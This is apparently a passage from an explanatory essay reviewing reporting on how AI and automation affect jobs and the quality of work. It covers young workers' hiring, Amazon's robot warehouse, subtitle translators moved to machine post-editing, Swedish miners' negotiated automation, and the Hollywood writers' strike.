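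The study also gives a reason to be careful with good news about pay. Teamsters' wages were rising shortly before they collapsed, and Cavounidis and colleagues think the age of the people entering an occupation is a better guide to its health. Demand for newly qualified lawyers may well be holding up, but the surging salaries that the Financial Times' *Pity the policymakers in the AI jobs tsunami* mentions as a sign of this are not proof.

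### A world without work

Even if AI shrinks many occupations, O'Connor doubts that it will ever leave people with nothing to do. In a May 2026 column reprinted by The Irish Times, she draws on an argument from Alex Imas, an economist who had just joined Google DeepMind, that as people get richer, they spend more on goods and services whose value comes partly from the person who provides them. As her own example, she says her first chopping board came from Ikea and her latest from a local carpenter who will re-sand it if she asks.

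The argument holds even though a machine could make an equally good board. Klein applies the same reasoning to coffee. Plenty of people have espresso machines at home, and there are more baristas than ever.

O'Connor has two caveats. First, if the gains from automation go to a small group at the top, many people could end up competing to please that group, which sounds much less pleasant than people buying goods such as chopping boards from one another. Second, customers have to be able to tell what a person made. In one experiment she cites, people bidding for art prints offered substantially less once they learned that AI had been even slightly involved. In another, people thought worse of a message's sender when told that AI had written it, but didn't suspect this when they weren't told. A human writer could therefore lose out to a machine even though readers would have preferred the human.

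Her first caveat seems more serious. Imas gives a good reason to think that some demand for human work will survive, but his argument doesn't show how many people will have such work or what they will earn. It also offers little to someone who loses an office job next year and has no talent for work like carpentry. Klein, who largely accepts Imas's view, worries that governments would handle the loss of 8 million jobs worse than the loss of 80 million, because they tend to blame the victims of a smaller shock.

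### The people who were never hired

Unemployment figures have so far been consistent with O'Connor's view. The American rate was 4.2 per cent in June 2026. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Anthropic's Claude to automate with less exposed workers, and found that unemployment had not worsened among the more exposed group relative to the other. The Yale Budget Lab found no significant change since late 2022 in how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed. A Danish study of 25,000 workers found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in any occupation, although it covered 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much weaker.

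The evidence on young people is more worrying. Since 2022, American employment in computing and mathematical occupations has risen 0.8 per cent among people over 27 but fallen 8 per cent among those aged 22 to 27, according to an Oxford Economics analysis cited by the Financial Times. McCrory also sees weaker hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs, in line with Stanford research that calls them "canaries in the coal mine". The teamster story only partly fits, because young men chose not to drive wagons, whereas many of these graduates have trained for the work and can't find any.

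AI isn't the only possible cause of weaker hiring among young workers. American interest rates began rising steeply in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and technology firms that had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap had reason to stop. Remote work could also reduce hiring, because new graduates are harder to train from a distance, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the computer jobs that score high on exposure to AI. Either could hurt the same young people in the same occupations. But the rise in interest rates in 2022 less easily explains why hiring was still softening in 2026. There is also still demand for programmers. Axios reported in May that openings for software engineers were up by more than 18 per cent in a year, while openings overall were down.

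Unemployment can stay low while hiring is weak, because a graduate who wanted an office job but works in a restaurant counts as employed. In June O'Connor wrote that "very little is actually happening in the labour market overall", with little hiring or firing and few people quitting. That may be a fair description of the whole market, but it understates how hard it is for young people to get into computing.

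### If the tools keep improving

O'Connor's observations about adoption come from people using the tools of 2025 and early 2026, and the tools have kept improving. Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. Lichtenberg points out that if Amodei is right, cheaper work may not create new demand for workers quickly enough, because markets and people need time to adjust. McCrory accepts that if AI begins to automate innovation itself, standard economic models allow for something like the upheaval Amodei fears, though he doesn't expect it soon.

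Faster progress matters more for Suleyman's first prediction, about what AI will be able to do, than for his second, about how much work it will have taken over. Even when a model usually succeeds, somebody still has to catch its mistakes. But several of the delays O'Connor describes come from tools that fit badly or need a lot of checking, and those delays should shrink as the tools improve. Suspicious staff and nervous insurers may take longer to accept them. A company that spends two years redesigning its work around a model will also be using a very different one by the end.

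Better tools could also threaten the creative workers O'Connor thought were safer, the people with the ideas. She already feared for those in the middle of creative production, such as people who draw storyboards or make special effects. "AI so far can't really come up with good new ideas", she told Allen in mid-2026, talking about film, advertising and other creative work. The words "so far" are important because later tools may not have that limit.

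## What automation does to the quality of work

When an employer rebuilds a job around the part a machine can do, as O'Connor describes, the work left for people may include the best or the worst parts of the old job. Which parts are left depends mostly on what the machine can do cheaply.

### The robot warehouse

She saw this at EMA4, the Amazon warehouse near Birmingham. Shelving units stand packed in the middle of each floor, behind a fence. Robots like very large robot vacuum cleaners slide under the units and carry them to gaps in the fence, where the pickers stand. A light shows the picker where to look on the unit, and a screen shows a picture of the item. Another light shows which box to put it in. The picker then presses a button, the robot leaves, and the next one brings another unit.

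Amazon still needs human pickers for their hands. A picker may have to lift a tiny bottle of nail varnish and then a dinner set. In *Inside the great deprofessionalisation*, a review of the book, Dunn (2026) points out that no robotic hand can yet do this as well and for as long as a person can, at the right price. O'Connor tried the job herself and found that she didn't have to make "a single decision", according to The Spectator Australia.

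Her estimate that each person picks three or four times as many items an hour helps explain why a less tiring job can be more monotonous. If a walking picker managed 100 items an hour (an invented figure), that would be one every 36 seconds, with much of the time spent walking. At three or four times that rate, the picker would handle an item every nine to 12 seconds while staying in one place.

The walking was hard on people's feet, but it let them talk briefly with colleagues they passed. One man told O'Connor he had asked for a transfer to the robot warehouse because it sounded exciting and might lead to promotion. He ended up feeling like a robot and transferred back. Dunn reports that some workers remove the clock from their screens to avoid watching the minutes pass. Still, the job in the robot warehouse is safer, and someone with bad knees might reasonably prefer it.

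Amazon also pays people in other countries to check videos of what happens at the shelves. Flanagan describes one of them, Affan in Costa Rica, who watches about 1,200 ten-second clips in a nine-hour shift and silently prays not to make a mistake. Affan has to be right 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows roughly one mistake a shift.

Dunn connects such jobs with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who wanted managers' rules to replace workers' judgement. Cloud Y (2026), in *We Are Not Machines Book Review*, goes further, arguing that Taylorism is the problem, not AI. That is partly right, since pickers at Rugeley were already following a handheld computer in 2013, so the robots can't have taken away their freedom to choose a route. But new technology can also let employers apply Taylor's methods to work that used to be hard to break into small tasks, such as translation.

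### From translating to checking

Petr Čermoch translates television subtitles from English into Czech. He once worked in a factory that made windows and doors, and he described translation to O'Connor as his dream job. The work takes a lot of judgement. English has one word for "you" while Czech has a formal and an informal one, so he has to decide how well two characters know each other and when that changes. Translators often have to reinvent puns. O'Connor's favourite example comes from the Asterix books, where Obelix's dog is Idéfix in French, from the term for an obsession, and Dogmatix in English.

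Agencies have since moved much of this work to machine translation post-editing (MTPE), in which a translator corrects a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. O'Connor describes the change in *How AI has de-skilled translation*, an issue of the Financial Times' The AI Shift. Čermoch told her that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it brought in MTPE. At those rates, a 45-minute episode that once paid $225 would now pay $67.50, so a translator's hourly pay holds up only if correcting an episode takes no more than 30 per cent of the time it took to translate it.

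That is one agency's rate. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, told O'Connor that agencies in her field had cut per-word rates by about half.

The translators say that correcting a decent draft isn't quick if they do it properly. Someone translating from scratch reads a line and thinks about how to say it in the other language, while someone checking a draft has to read it alongside the original, spot every difference and decide whether it matters. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, called checking "two or three times harder".

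The machine draft also makes it harder to think of something better. Čermoch compares post-editing to counting to 100 while somebody whispers random numbers in your ear. Translators miss how absorbed they could become when working from scratch, and the lower pay means they have to hurry while still catching every mistake.

If "harder" meant that the work took twice as long, a careful translator on the $1.50 rate would earn 15 per cent of their old hourly pay. Hardly anyone could live on that, so translators have good reason to check less thoroughly or leave. Many experienced translators told O'Connor that they refuse MTPE work, and less skilled people are taking their place. She calls this de-skilling, meaning that the job comes to need less skill or judgement. But translators say that checking a text well takes as much skill as ever, so it may be more accurate to say that the agencies have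 stopped paying for that skill.

Newcomers seem wary too. *Integrating post-editing into the subtitling classroom* describes teaching experiments with 36 master's students in Spain and Britain. Most wanted more training in post-editing subtitles, but they were reluctant to do it for a living.

### What happened to the subtitles

O'Connor told Allen about a big Swedish study which found that subtitles had got worse on every measure after the switch to MTPE. She didn't name it, but it is very probably Hagström and Pedersen's *Subtitles in the 2020s* (2022). It compared Swedish subtitles for 13 episodes of English-language television, first shown in Sweden between 2012 and 2018, with those for 13 similar episodes from the summer of 2020. The same company produced all the subtitles, and by 2020 it had announced that it was using MTPE. The episodes came from a range of documentaries and reality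 series, though O'Connor remembers the study as covering one show.

| Type of error | 2010s subtitles | 2020 subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 11 | 135 |
| Style | 2 | 13 |
| Grammar, spelling and idiom | 30 | 217 |
| Line breaks, timing, punctuation and reading speed | 69 | 369 |
| Total | 112 | 734 |
| Errors per 100 subtitles | 2.1 | 11.3 |

Nearly nine in ten of the errors in the 2020 subtitles were minor. In one, a husband complaining about a washer and dryer in the bathroom appeared to say they were in the toilet. But 19 errors were serious, and the older subtitles had no serious errors.

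Awkward line breaks rose from 43 to 129, which fits what the translators say about checking. Hagström and Pedersen suggest that subtitlers break lines half-automatically as they type, so the habit doesn't help them when the text is already there.

The study has some weaknesses. One of the researchers, a professional subtitler, marked all the episodes and apparently knew which period each came from, although the other checked a sample and mostly agreed. The researchers call the difference statistically significant but report a p-value of 0.2, which would mean it wasn't. Recalculating from their averages and standard deviations gives about 0.02, so this is probably a misprint. They also stress that their results apply only to the daytime programmes they studied, and that the post-editors may not have had proper training. They didn't measure pay or working time, so the errors could come from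 poor drafts, rushed checking or both.

Some other evidence is more favourable to MTPE. In a small study by Koglin et al. (2022), post-edited subtitles did well on meaning and language but less well on technical matters. In *Quality assessment of machine-translated post-edited subtitles* (Koglin et al., 2023), 48.4 per cent of the Brazilian translators surveyed judged such subtitles satisfactory and another 28.1 per cent very satisfactory.

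The software is also improving. In *A Case Study on Contextual Machine Translation* (2024), Vincent, Prescott and colleagues gave a translation system background information about the programme, and professional post-editors found significantly fewer context errors. Such information might help the system choose between a formal and an informal "you".

Better machine drafts would be good for viewers, but they wouldn't give Čermoch back the part of the job he loved. They might even end his job, since O'Connor hears that more companies are now happy enough with the machine's output to drop the human check.

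She also worries that viewers won't notice what they are losing, because people who need subtitles usually can't compare them with the original. Hagström is now studying whether viewers' understanding suffers, in Stockholm University's *Machine translation and viewer comprehension and experience*. O'Connor accepts that lower quality for a lower price is often a good trade for people. The Luddites, the English textile workers who fought the new machinery of the early 19th century, complained that machine-made stockings fell apart, but mechanisation also let many more people own a second outfit.

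### Fewer translators as well

O'Connor met few people who had completely lost their jobs. But in the same issue of the newsletter, John Burn-Murdoch shows that the number of American translators has fallen markedly in the past five years. Their share of all US employment is down almost 20 per cent from its peak, and their typical pay has fallen below the economy-wide average for the first time. Their numbers had already almost stopped growing around 2010, as Google Translate became popular.

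These figures leave out freelancers, who probably did worse. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT came out. The timing is consistent with software causing the drop, but doesn't prove that it caused all of it.

For translators, the work got worse and jobs became fewer at the same time. O'Connor presents the loss of what people like about their work as an alternative to the usual story of mass job losses, but machine translation post-editing (MTPE) may be a step towards using no translator at all. Someone who interviewed only the translators still working would find it hard to tell whether the job had just got worse or was also disappearing.

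### Why experienced programmers mind less

AI can now write computer code too, yet O'Connor found that experienced software developers were much more positive. Most of those she met saw writing code as a means of solving problems with computers. They now spend more time working out what to build, talking to clients and co-ordinating people and AI agents. Her brother, a developer, directs a swarm of agents and says he feels a bit superhuman. Many developers are also exhausted, because customers want more software now that it is cheaper to make, and new projects fill the time they save.

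Burn-Murdoch thinks the outcome depends on which part of the job AI takes over. In software it took the laborious typing, while in translation it took the creative problem-solving. He adds that junior developers used to do a lot of the routine coding, so the change that pleases their seniors could deprive them of a way into the profession.

Flanagan instead emphasises that developers are in demand and nobody could force the tools on them. If developers are happier mainly because of the task, they should stay fairly content even when a manager makes them check AI-written code at a fixed pace, but if the main reason is bargaining power, they could end up as miserable as the translators. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the developers had both advantages.

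An employer can also make a job worse with AI without automating any of it. O'Connor told Allen about a copywriter at a biotech company in Georgia whose manager feared that Google was marking down the company's pages because they looked AI-written. An AI detector flagged the copywriter's articles, although she had written them herself. During a meeting, she typed out what her manager was saying, and the detector flagged that too. He laughed, but she still had to put any article with a high score through a "humanizer", an AI tool that disguised her prose by adding spelling and grammar mistakes.

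### Who controls the machines

O'Connor puts most weight on whether workers control when and how they use a tool, and she hears the difference in how they talk. A Swedish miner said of a self-driving truck, "We send him away, then we send him back." An Amazon worker told her that when the robot moves, "you have to move with the robot".

The miner works in northern Sweden for Boliden, according to Yang. The mine is about a kilometre and a half deep, and it is dark, humid and claustrophobic at the bottom. Miners used to drive the vehicles there. Now they sit in a control room watching screens, with a pedal and a joystick for when a truck gets stuck. One of them told O'Connor that the new job was quieter and safer, and that he could listen to the ice hockey while he worked.

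Under a Swedish arrangement called co-determination, employers must negotiate with workers before making a major change to their work, though management keeps the final say. At Boliden, managers wanted the control room on the surface, which seemed the obvious place for it. The miners objected because they would have lost the higher pay for working underground. The two sides agreed to put the room halfway down the mine, next to the canteen. O'Connor argues that this odd-looking compromise was efficient, because the alternative could have been a long dispute and no self-driving trucks.

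They also negotiated over a system that would show everyone's location underground. It had obvious safety benefits, but some miners feared that managers would eventually use it to time their toilet breaks. So Boliden paid the supplier to change the software. Managers now see numbered tags instead of names, and in an emergency or an accident investigation, the union and the employer each enter a password to reveal the names.

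The miners had strong support. Flanagan says that 70 per cent of workers belong to a union and that a displaced worker gets 80 per cent of previous earnings. Union representatives sit on Boliden's board, so they knew the company had to cut costs to keep digging deeper. Yang reports that a union official praised automation for doubling productivity, a gain that is easier to welcome in a mine with a longer future.

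Hollywood's screenwriters had to fight harder. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, was about to negotiate a new contract with the studios when ChatGPT came out in 2022. The writers foresaw that studios would have AI draft scripts and pay writers less to polish them, much as in MTPE.

After a 148-day strike, which was also about pay, Hollywood's writers won a contract that allows AI but removes much of the studios' incentive to use it against them. Studios can't treat AI text as "source material" that a writer revises at a lower rate, and writers decide whether to use the tools. O'Connor credits the writers with negotiating while AI was still much worse than they were at writing.

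She adds that many people don't think the strike was good for the industry. A lot of production has left Los Angeles for cheaper places, though not only because of the strike. Studios can still choose not to commission scripts, even when a contract protects what writers earn for them. These deals also last only three or four years, so the writers will have to defend their terms again when AI is much better.

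### What machines should do

Like Weizenbaum, O'Connor wants people to ask whether a machine should do their job, not only whether it can or will. She told Info-Tech Research Group about Jennifer, a Dutch nurse who sits with dying patients and holds their hands. O'Connor doubts that a machine will ever be able to do what Jennifer does, and thinks it shouldn't even if it could.

Jennifer's employer, Buurtzorg, asks this about work in general. Many home-care services split care into timed tasks and send whoever is cheapest for each. At Buurtzorg, small teams of qualified nurses manage themselves and do everything, including making sandwiches. A nurse who visits every day may notice that a patient has thrown the sandwich away three days running, which could be a sign of serious illness or just mean that the patient dislikes the cheese. O'Connor says that Buurtzorg provides the same level of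 service with far fewer hours of care, and that its clients are happier. She admits that some nurses can't cope with so much responsibility, and that other countries, including Britain, have struggled to copy the model.

For other workplaces, O'Connor borrows two questions from the critic Neil Postman about what problem a technology solves and whose problem it is. She adds a third, about whether there are other ways to solve it. With MTPE, the problem was the cost of subtitles, and it was mainly a problem for the agencies and their clients. But viewers of programmes that nobody could afford to subtitle had a problem too, so asking what AI should do won't always produce the answer translators want. O'Connor also concedes that some people have far more power than others to act on their answer.

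### Chosen cases

O'Connor picked workplaces that were already being disrupted, so her cases can't show how common these outcomes are. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of control. The miners had a strong union, and automation moved them away from a nasty, dangerous place. The Amazon pickers had less say, and their robots left them with the most repetitive part of the work. A strong union at EMA4 might have won a slower pace or more variety, but workers would still have had to move items from shelves to boxes.

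O'Connor's own reporting is a reason not to treat oversight as the answer. According to The Spectator Australia, some people who now supervise self-driving lorries are lonely, although their job sounds similar to the miners'.

Reviewers liked the reporting. Penguin's Australian page for the book quotes Emma Duncan of The Times calling it "rooted in reality and populated by people". It also quotes Carl Benedikt Frey, co-author of the 47 per cent estimate, praising O'Connor for looking at what technology is already doing "instead of speculating". Publishers select favourable quotes, but Dunn and Flanagan also admire the book in their full reviews.

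They are less sure how far its hopeful examples can spread. Dunn calls the good cases exceptions and thinks capitalism generally favours managers and owners. O'Connor herself says other countries can't relive 200 years of Swedish industrial history, so she more modestly advises managers to involve workers early, because they know which tools will help. Flanagan wants to go further and asks why people accept their own country's bargaining rules as if they couldn't be changed.

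Workers without Sweden's institutions sometimes win. Louise Marston, who has an interest because her fund backs technology for workers, describes lorry drivers at Tesco's depot in Dagenham, east London. They faced AI cameras in their cabs and felt that nobody had consulted them. They started a petition proposing other ways to keep the lorries safe, and Tesco had to reconsider.
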